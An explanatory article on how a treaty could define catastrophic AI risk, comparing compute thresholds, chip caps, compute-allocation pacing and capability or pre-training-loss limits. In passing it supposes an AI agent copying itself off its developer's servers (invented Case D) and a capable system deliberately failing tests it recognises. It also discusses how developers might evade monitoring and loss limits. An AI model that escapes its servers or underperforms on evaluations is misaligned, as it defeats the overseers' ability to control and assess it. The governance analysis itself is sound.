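# How a treaty could define catastrophic AI risk

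## What a treaty definition of catastrophic AI risk has to do

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an artificial intelligence system causes, or helps someone cause, death and destruction on a very large scale. The usual examples are a biological weapon, a major cyberattack, and a system that its makers can no longer control. Experts disagree about how likely these are. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects several reasons from proposals for governments to deal with the risk jointly. The supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking on anyone takes cooperation. The harm would cross borders. Competing states may also skimp on safety unless their rivals accept the same limits.

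A treaty on catastrophic AI risk needs a scope clause, which defines the things, acts or events its obligations apply to. Much of the rest of the treaty depends on this clause. Suppose each Party (a state bound by the treaty) promises to admit inspectors wherever a company trains a "covered model". Until the scope clause identifies those models, nobody knows which sites inspectors can enter, who has to file reports, or whose project has to stop.

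No treaty in force defines catastrophic AI risk. The nearest candidate, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, according to Wahl in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, but in October 2026 it had only the European Union's. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties that would define the risk, and California and the European Union have put related definitions into law. In September 2026, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* was still urging states to act.

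### Some vocabulary

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. During training, a computer sets these numbers by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring how wrong its predictions are, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. The longest stage, pre-training, uses a huge and varied body of data. Shorter stages then shape the model for particular tasks.

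Engineers measure the arithmetic used to train an AI model in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. The measure is a total, not a speed, and the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros), so developers run many thousands of chips side by side. A limit stated in FLOP is called a compute threshold. The total depends on which computation is included. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act also counts later training and the computation used to produce artificial training data.

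"Frontier model" loosely means one of the most capable models of its day. At a 2023 summit, the British government used the term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones then available. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency at AI companies, uses it for a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Unlike the British definition, this threshold stays the same as the technology advances, until someone changes it.

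A derived model is one that a developer makes from one or more existing models. In fine-tuning, the developer trains an existing model further on new data. In distillation, the developer trains a second, usually smaller, model to imitate the outputs of the first. In merging, the developer combines the parameters of several models into one.

### What follows from being covered

How exact a definition has to be depends on what it triggers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) separates the metric of a threshold (what it measures) from its function (what happens when a model crosses it), and treaty proposals give the same metric, training compute, different functions. Scholefield and colleagues report that Robert Trager and colleagues would begin regulation at 10^24 FLOP, whereas Miotti and Akash Wasil would let only a single multinational consortium build above that figure. Tolga Bilge's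 draft forbids everything above 2.5×10^25. A language model that needs 3×10^25 FLOP to train would therefore be illegal under Bilge's draft. Under the EU's AI Act, its developer has to assess and reduce the risks. Under President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, the developer would not have had to report it, because reporting for such models started at 10^26.

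A duty to report is the least burdensome obligation a definition can trigger. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. A report that turns out not to qualify wastes only a little of a few people's time, so the wording can be fairly loose, within limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the governor's request, warns that over-inclusive criteria in other fields have made important information hard to pick out. It recommends starting from a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later.

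Inspection is more intrusive, because foreign officials may see trade secrets or military work in the same data centre. Before signing, a government will want to know which buildings inspectors can enter.

A ban requires someone to give up a project that may have cost a fortune, and they have to be able to tell in advance what is prohibited. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, traces this demand to two legal doctrines. EU law requires that people can know precisely what their obligations are. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute is defective if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Both doctrines protect individuals from their own governments, whereas a treaty mainly binds governments, so they apply only by analogy. The analogy seems good, because a state that cannot tell whether it is in breach cannot reliably comply,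 and its accusers will have trouble convincing anyone else.

A treaty might also allow sanctions, or even force, against a state that breaks it. An attack on a data centre can't be undone, and a vague definition would give a pretext to any government that wanted one. The definition that triggers these penalties therefore has to rest on facts that governments hostile to each other would interpret the same way. A definition that is adequate for reporting could be dangerous here, so a treaty with several kinds of obligation may need several definitions.

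SB 53 already works like this on a small scale. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish basic information about it when releasing it. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a number of casualties or an amount of damage.

### Narrow, verifiable, stable

If a treaty is confined to catastrophic AI risk, its definition of that risk should be narrow, verifiable and stable. A narrow definition covers what could plausibly lead to a catastrophe and little else. A verifiable one allows other states to check whether it applies. A stable one still covers the right things as the technology changes.

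SB 53 is a useful place to start, because its drafters expected their own definitions to go out of date. Section 22757.14, in the archive copy of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), orders the state's Department of Technology to review the meanings of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. Among other things, the department has to consider:

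- whether people can tell, before they start to train or deploy a model, that the definition will cover them
- how complicated it is to work out whether the definition covers a given person or model
- whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer

All of these mostly concern the second test. The yearly review itself is an attempt to meet the third. The legislature addresses the first only in a general statement of purpose, saying that it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

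#### Narrow

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating, given the rule's purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Schuett shows that common definitions of AI are both. Defining AI as a system that can achieve goals in the world includes programs that play board games. It also excludes a self-driving car that is bad at spotting pedestrians, because the car fails at its goal, even though regulators should worry about such a car.

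A definition based on a capability more closely tied to catastrophe can still cover harmless systems. For very advanced AI, Schuett suggests a definition based on "recursive self-improvement", meaning an agent's ability to "iteratively improve its own performance". That wording would also cover a program that learns chess by playing against itself.

An overly broad definition is a bigger problem in a treaty than in a domestic law, because a legislature can amend its own law but a government needs other states' consent to narrow a treaty. Until they agree, those states have a say over the government's ordinary software industry, and perhaps its armed forces. States that worry about sovereignty therefore want a narrow definition.

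The Council of Europe's convention is a mild example of states keeping control over how a treaty's rules reach companies at home. It has no inspectors or bans, but its drafters still left that choice to governments. Under Article 3, each Party declares how it will deal with private companies, and the declarations are in the entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". The EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) records as ratifying on May 15, will rely on its own AI Act.

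#### Verifiable

The three items from SB 53 closely match a passage in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which explains why they matter. A developer can estimate training computation before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists and see its effect on society only after release. A rule about how to train a model is of little use if the developer learns only after release that the rule applied.

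On outside checking, the report cites an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. It warns that such rules may fail through widespread "null compliance".

In a treaty, the outside party is a rival government, which is a much harder case than a California state regulator. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) quotes British guidance that a threshold should rest on "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met it. This is a good standard, but states usually don't have the same information, and better wording can't supply it. Drafters can instead pick facts that leave traces outside the developer's facilities, or that inspectors can reproduce for themselves.

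#### Stable

A definition can last because its terms do not age, or because someone can update it. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed FLOP threshold gradually comes to correspond to a more capable model than its drafters intended. The California report therefore recommends that rule-makers be able to replace the metric as well as the number. SB 53 goes only part of the way, because the Department of Technology recommends changes but the legislature has to pass them. A treaty has no legislature, and some of its Parties may benefit from keeping an outdated number.

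It is hard for a definition to do well on all three tests at once. "AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe" is narrow and will never go out of date, but two governments could disagree about whether a particular system qualifies. "Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP" is far easier to check but goes out of date. Schuett found much the same trade-off in existing definitions of AI, which were flexible enough that some had lasted for decades, but were imprecise. Definitions based on a technical method were precise, but Schuett could not say whether developers would keep using those methods.

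Schuett proposes combining elements, for instance by regulating facial recognition only when the police use it and it relies on a particular training method. This reduces over-inclusion, but each added element also gives developers another way to avoid the definition. A developer could change the training method, for example, and fall outside the definition while doing the same thing as before. That is a serious drawback in a treaty on catastrophe, where one missed case might be the one that causes it.

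### Four invented cases

Definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same facts. The four cases below, and the systems in them, are invented.

- Case A is a general-purpose model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP. It shows no dangerous ability.
- Case B is a specialised biology model trained with 10^23 FLOP.
- Case C is a model distilled from A, using 5×10^23 FLOP.
- Case D is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, which copied itself off its developer's servers. The developer shut it down after a week. Nobody was hurt.

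Model A tests whether a definition is too broad. It was trained with twice the computation that makes a model "frontier" in California, but testing has so far found no sign that it could hurt anyone. Whether a treaty should still cover it depends on how much one trusts the testing and on whether coverage would mean filling in a form or being ordered to stop.

B used one two-thousandth of A's computation, but it may be the more worrying of the two. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how users of MegaSyn, a drug design tool, set it to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Biden's order set a separate reporting threshold for this kind of model, at 10^23 FLOP for those trained mainly on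 biological sequence data. Applying that threshold to every model would cover a great many harmless ones, since more than 200 models had already reached it by the article's count.

Training C took one four-hundredth of the computation used to train A, but much of what C can do comes from A. The drafters have to decide whether A's 2×10^26 operations count towards C's total. If they do, the treaty treats C the same way as A. Otherwise, C looks like a small model trained from scratch with little computation.

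D is an event, whereas the other three are models, and its description omits how much computation went into it. A scope clause based only on model size might not cover D. A clause based on deaths and damage would not cover it either, because D involves neither, although many people would say that such a treaty should cover an AI system at large for a week.

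## Thresholds on training computation

Most proposals for an AI treaty define their scope with a compute threshold, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models could do more harm. The people drafting these treaties know that this pattern is loose. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use computation as a proxy.

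Training computation has several advantages as a proxy. A quantity such as 10^24 FLOP is the same in every country, and a developer can calculate the figure in advance. Other governments can check it, at least roughly, because training on this scale takes thousands of specialised chips that are expensive and come from only a few suppliers. Most of the alternatives that Scholefield and colleagues list do worse on these criteria. For instance, a model's architecture is hard to express as a number, and there is no standard measure of the quality of training data.

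A newer alternative to training computation is pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text at the end of pre-training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies pause at common limits based partly on loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied with figures for Anthropic's models, but warned that a limit based on loss would need other rules to offset its drawbacks. Pre-training loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

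A compute threshold can also limit which developers a treaty covers. A university lab that trains far below the threshold knows it is exempt without testing anything. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds as the best available way to reduce the burden of regulation. It also quotes an objection from California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who asked whether the law should look at a system's actual risks instead.

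Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, offer a partial answer, which is to use the threshold only to select models for further scrutiny. The developer would notify the regulator, evaluators would test the model, and the results would help determine what precautions it needs. The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose is similar. Auditors would examine models above its compute threshold, along with the developers' security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

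### Two drafts that ban large training runs

Other drafts use the threshold itself to decide what is illegal. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a full treaty text, which Scholefield and colleagues credit to Miotti and Wasil jointly. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, governments must make developers show that they follow safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits. Above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, governments must prohibit the system, whether civilian or military. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much computation they use. The Parties would review the thresholds at least once a year in Geneva.

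The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, also bans training above 10^24 FLOP, but it starts monitoring at 10^22. Between these thresholds, a government must report each run before it starts and give inspectors access to the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the site. Runs below 10^22 need no approval. A technical body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10^24.

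The MIRI draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the draft adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser has to establish how much computation a developer used, but not what the developer intended.

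The drafts differ on how to treat models that already exist. Miotti's draft bans possessing or using any system above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025, and consider it infeasible to stop people from using the ones whose weights anyone can download. Their draft bans only new training, and sets a lower compute limit on further training of existing models. This seems easier to enforce, because a state can find a large data centre but can't search every hard drive that might hold a copy of a model.

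The table sets both drafts beside Bilge's, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, and the two domestic laws.

| Text | Lower threshold (FLOP) | Upper threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21: safeguards required | 10^24: ban, including possession and use |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^22: approval and monitoring | 10^24: ban on new training |
| Bilge | 10^23: only a joint international laboratory may build | 2.5×10^25: ban |
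| EU AI Act | 10^25: developer must assess and reduce risks | none |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26: developer must publish information | none |

California's figure is 100 times the level at which the first two drafts ban training, and 100,000 times Miotti's lower threshold. Part of the gap arises because SB 53 is meant to collect information about the newest models, whereas the drafts are meant to stop training well short of any danger, with a margin for improvements in algorithms. Scher and colleagues say that their numbers are guesses.

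Of the four invented cases, both drafts would ban model A, which used 200 times the permitted computation but showed no dangerous ability. They would regulate B, the biology model, which falls below the EU and California thresholds. They would also regulate C, the distilled model, if only its own training counts. Whether they would cover D, the escaped agent, depends on its training computation, which is unknown.

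A rule that starts at 10^21 or 10^22 would catch B, but it would cover even more harmless models than one that starts at 10^23.

### How to count the operations

Developers estimate the computation for pre-training a language model with a simple rule: six operations per parameter for every token of training text. (A token is a word or part of one.) Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the sum is

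6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This run would be illegal under both drafts because it is about six times their limit, but it would fall below the EU and California thresholds. To stay under 10^24, the developer would have to cut the training text to about 2.4 trillion tokens or build a smaller model. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only that fraction counts under the rule. An inspector who knows the design and the amount of data can do the same calculation.

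The figure for training computation is still only an estimate of one stage of training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that ambiguity about how to count computation creates loopholes, and that a badly designed rule could discourage developers from reducing risks. For example, if computation used to make a model safer counts towards the limit, a developer close to the limit has a reason to skimp on safety.

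The word "operation" is ambiguous because chips can work with numbers 32, 16 or 8 bits long, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. The MIRI draft converts everything to 16-bit operations, then counts whichever is higher, that figure or the number of operations actually performed. If converted in proportion to length, as the draft does when it rates chips, 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers equal 5×10^23 16-bit operations. The higher figure is 10^24, so a developer can't lower the count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The same number of operations on 32-bit numbers would count as 2×10^24.

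Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation but gives no conversion for other lengths. Modern training mostly uses shorter numbers, so the Parties would have to agree on one. If they also scaled by length, an 8-bit operation would count as a quarter of a FLOP, and a developer could perform 4×10^24 of them before reaching the ban. The two drafts appear to have the same limit, but Miotti's would allow this developer four times as many operations as the other.

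It is also ambiguous which computation should count toward a threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training computation when the EU was drafting its AI Act, so counting only pre-training left little out. Developers now also use significant amounts of computation to train models in reasoning after pre-training and to generate artificial data.

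The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training in which a system plays against itself. It excludes prompting a finished model, because prompting does not change the parameters. As worded, the definition also excludes using one model to write training text for another, although the second model's training would count.

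### Sixteen chips

People could evade a limit on training by training in secret, so the MIRI draft also limits the hardware they may keep outside monitored sites. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection, or are networked to work on a job together. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building would put them over it.

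The number 16 follows from the thresholds. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.58×10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, in 7.3 days, and 10^24 in two years. Scher and colleagues get the same figures by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and chips that are busy half the time.

The cap therefore makes the ban much harder to evade than the monitoring. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could pass 10^22 in a little over a week and reach more than ten times that amount in three months. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed innocuous. They mention eight chips as a possible stricter limit. Miotti's lower threshold would be even harder to enforce, since the same 16 chips would reach 10^21 in under 18 hours.

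Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident. How easily deliberate violators could be found depends on the size of their cluster. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of under 100 may be quite difficult to find. For these small clusters, the draft relies on sales records and whistleblowers, and its memory and connection limits are meant to make it harder to spread one large job over many small sites. The possibility that a determined state could still do this is probably the weakest point in the claim that computation is easy to verify.

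### The 150-kiloton precedent

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits are common in treaties because they prevent disputes over the meaning of words. One of their examples is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapons tests with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty's history only partly supports their argument. Nobody disputed what 150 kilotons meant, but the two governments spent much of the next 15 years arguing about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

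Each side used seismometers to measure the other's explosions from a distance, but the strength of the signal depends on the rock as well as the bomb. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmitted shocks more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so American analysts who used a formula based on Nevada overestimated Soviet yields. During the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the evidence was also consistent with compliance. The treaty remained unratified throughout, although both governments said they would respect the limit.

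They settled the matter by measuring explosions at the test site. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists attend a nuclear test and measure it. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and recorded how fast the shock wave crushed it, a way of measuring yield that depends much less on distant geology. In 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed such measurements for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, as well as inspections and seismic stations on each other's territory. The treaty entered into force that December. The two sides also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because even a bomb's designers could not predict its yield exactly.

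A FLOP limit is also hard to verify from outside. A rival government might estimate how many chips a data centre contains and how much power it draws, but it would struggle to tell how heavily the chips were being used or for what. A training run also produces no seismic signal. Placing inspectors at the site from the start, as the MIRI draft does, would avoid a decade of arguing over remote estimates, if governments will accept it. The drafters could also borrow the tolerance for small errors, so that a run that ends at 1.02×10^24 FLOP because someone miscounted isn't grounds for sanctions.

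### Limits on what the computation is for

A threshold on each training run does not restrict most of a company's other computation. Researchers can still test thousands of new methods in experiments far smaller than the limit. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that this would produce a "software overhang". If a rule delays large runs but not research, unused improvements accumulate, and AI may advance suddenly once regulators approve the next run. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by restricting research as well.

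In November 2026 several researchers proposed another method, meant first for AI companies, that limits the total computation a company spends on making AI more capable, whatever the size of each run. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which computation would count toward the limit. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, and under which cutting the computation would slow progress even if companies relabeled their work to get around it.

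Counting everything an AI company does would meet all of these aims. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition, so that companies can use the rest of their computation for safety research and for serving outside customers. They would still rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They also ignore activities that use very little computation. Two of their exemptions are for "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If these prove too hard to judge, they suggest dropping one or both, which would make the definition broader but easier to apply.

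*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could account for its use of computation. The company logs every job in GPU-hours, the total time its chips spend on the job, along with details such as who ran it and with what code. It converts the hours to a common unit, because newer chips do more in an hour, and sorts the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Work that serves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. In a hypothetical example, capabilities work falls from 66% of a company's computation to 20%.

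Lifland distinguishes two kinds of evasion that the auditor has to catch: misdescribing work that the auditor can see, and doing work on chips that the auditor can't. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but they argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead them. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. If the 6% is a share of all the company's computation, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. A cap stated as a share also allows more computation as a company gets more chips, so a treaty would probably need a limit on the total too.

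Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any given detail. They see the year's delay as time to set up something more durable, possibly MIRI's agreement. Companies have started to publish some of the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computation, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

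Telling safety research from capabilities research would be harder between rival states than between a company and its auditor. An inspector can check a training run against a threshold of 10^24 operations with a count, but checking a limit on activities requires reading a rival's code and judging what an experiment was for. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, predicted that even within one country, regulators would find the distinction very difficult to draw because most work is a mixture. It suggested setting aside a minimum share of computation for safety and making companies publish nearly everything they do with it. A company that used this share to improve its models would then hand the results to its competitors. That might work among American companies, but a government worried about a foreign rival may not want the results published.

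## Thresholds on what a model can do

A capability threshold covers a model because of something it can do, such as guiding an amateur through making a nerve agent. The argument for this kind of threshold is that it applies directly to what people fear. The amount of computation used to build a model is only a sign of danger, and it can mislead in both directions. A ban on models that give expert-level help with biological weapons would cover B, the small biology model from the invented cases, if B could in fact give such help. It would not cover A, despite A's 2×10^26 operations. The ban also would not need revising if a better algorithm let someone build the same dangerous model with a tenth of the computation.

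On paper, then, a capability threshold is narrower than a compute threshold and ages better. The trouble is checking it.

### Abilities and scores

The simplest clause names an ability that a model might have. AI companies already do this in their safety policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, refers to one threshold for automating AI research and another for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Automated research is a concern, even though it kills nobody directly, because it could quickly produce models with other dangerous abilities before anyone has learned to test for them.

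Anthropic had revised both thresholds since its previous risk report. A company can change a threshold whenever the wording turns out badly, but parties to a treaty would have to renegotiate it, and by then each would know which wording suited its own developers.

Words like "expert-level" and "automate" also leave room for dispute over how good the experts are and how much of the research the model must do. Drafters could use a test score instead. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, for example, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single scale, and a clause could cover every model that scores above a certain point.

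That would give the Parties a number, but it would lose the main attraction of a capability threshold. A would do well on a general index, while B, which has one narrow skill, would probably do badly. The clause would then cover A, which is harmless, and miss B, which is dangerous, much as a compute threshold does. The developer would also learn the result only after training.

A test of one dangerous skill avoids this problem, but someone has to keep making it harder. Once models get nearly everything right, the test can't distinguish a model slightly above the threshold from one far above it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has been running into measurement problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

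### Testing for the destruction of humanity

The MIRI draft has the most extreme capability definition. Its treaty text defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction, which Scher and colleagues call an operational definition. Their introduction describes superintelligence more loosely, as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks".

An operational definition normally comes with a test for whether something meets it. The only conclusive test here is to let the AI attempt the task. Testers could examine parts of the task, such as designing a pathogen in simulation or breaking into a practice network, but somebody would still have to judge whether an AI that managed the parts could carry out the whole. Success also depends on the world's defences, so the same system might meet the definition one year and not the next. A system that did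 meet it could presumably also work out that it was being tested and fail on purpose.

According to the draft, any such test would also come too late. The draft is meant to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system, and it says there is no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once such a system exists, a treaty has to control its use as well as its training, which the draft says would probably require more invasive measures. It applies the same argument to AI that could automate much of AI development, because such AI might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware. The draft therefore defines its purpose by what AI can do, but sets its legal limit as a number of operations.

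This seems a strong objection to using a capability threshold to ban the creation of a model. It is much weaker if crossing the threshold has less final consequences, because a government can test a finished model before its developer releases it, and then require tighter security or delay the release.

### Limits on pre-training loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants to base common limits on pre-training loss, which is partway between a measure of computation and a measure of ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should use it to compare their models, and he published OpenAI's own figures.

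At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate the loss, the developer takes the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, takes the negative of its logarithm, and averages over the whole text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token).

Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A model with a lower loss predicts better, so a limit on loss forbids developers from going below some figure.

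In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text. He does not know what those abilities will be, and adds that developers may not be testing for them today. This is a weakness of clauses that name abilities, since drafters can only list the ones they have thought of. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would promise not to cross a common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the current monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning.

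Lorica (2026) also notes, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Unlike a FLOP threshold, a loss limit does not become looser as algorithms improve.

Kaplan nevertheless gives three reasons why loss alone would be a poor limit. The fullest account of them outside Anthropic is a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

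One problem with a limit on loss is that loss misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If the world had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4, most of that progress might not have triggered it.

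Kaplan also thinks the limit would be easy to game. A developer could adjust how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Zach Stein-Perlman raised the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but agreed that a developer could sabotage the result on a particular dataset. An inspector could perhaps test the model on a secret text, so that a developer could cheat only by making the model worse at predicting text in general. But the developer could then repair the damage in later training, which the limit doesn't cover.

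The last drawback is that such a treaty would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models aims their developers did not intend. In this kind of training, a model practises in artificial environments that reward success. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

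Comparisons between companies also need care, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 0.70, and another splits it into 350 tokens, with an average loss of 0.50. Both have a total loss of 175, so they predict the passage equally well, but only the second would break a rule against losses below 0.68. Dividing the total by characters instead of tokens gives 0.175 for both. OpenAI staff told critics that such adjustments weren't hard, and they seem to be right. The Parties would still have to agree on a text to test models on. OpenAI used code from its own private codebase, which it is unlikely to give to a foreign inspector.

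*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with lower perplexity, and therefore lower loss, is not always the more accurate one, because both measures also depend on confidence. Suppose two models each make ten predictions. The first gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 every time, so its top choice is always right and its average loss is 0.51. The second gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 nine times, but on the tenth it gives the correct token 0.4 and a wrong token a higher probability. Its average loss is 0.10, even though it made a mistake and the first model didn't. This matters less over a large body of text, but it is a reason not to treat a difference of 0.01 in loss between two models as proof that one is more capable.

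Developers could also reach a limit suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, a developer would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new rate it would take about seven weeks, which would leave the Parties little time to convene a conference. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the apparent acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts that it is.

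Loss would not help with B, because a model trained on genetic sequences has no meaningful score on English text or computer code.

Pachocki and Kaplan agree more than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki did propose limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A treaty that used these capability measurements would depend on tests of finished models.

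### Why a failed test proves little

A model that fails a task when asked plainly may succeed when the tester writes better instructions, provides tools or allows more attempts. If the model refuses, the tester may be able to train it not to. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for these efforts to bring out everything a model can do.

Because test results depend on elicitation, success shows that a model has an ability, but failure shows only that the tester's methods didn't work in the time available. An inspector with two days and an ordinary user account might find nothing, even if a criminal group with six months and a stolen copy of the model could find a great deal. A developer that wants its model to stay below the threshold also has no reason to test it thoroughly, and another government would struggle to tell whether it had.

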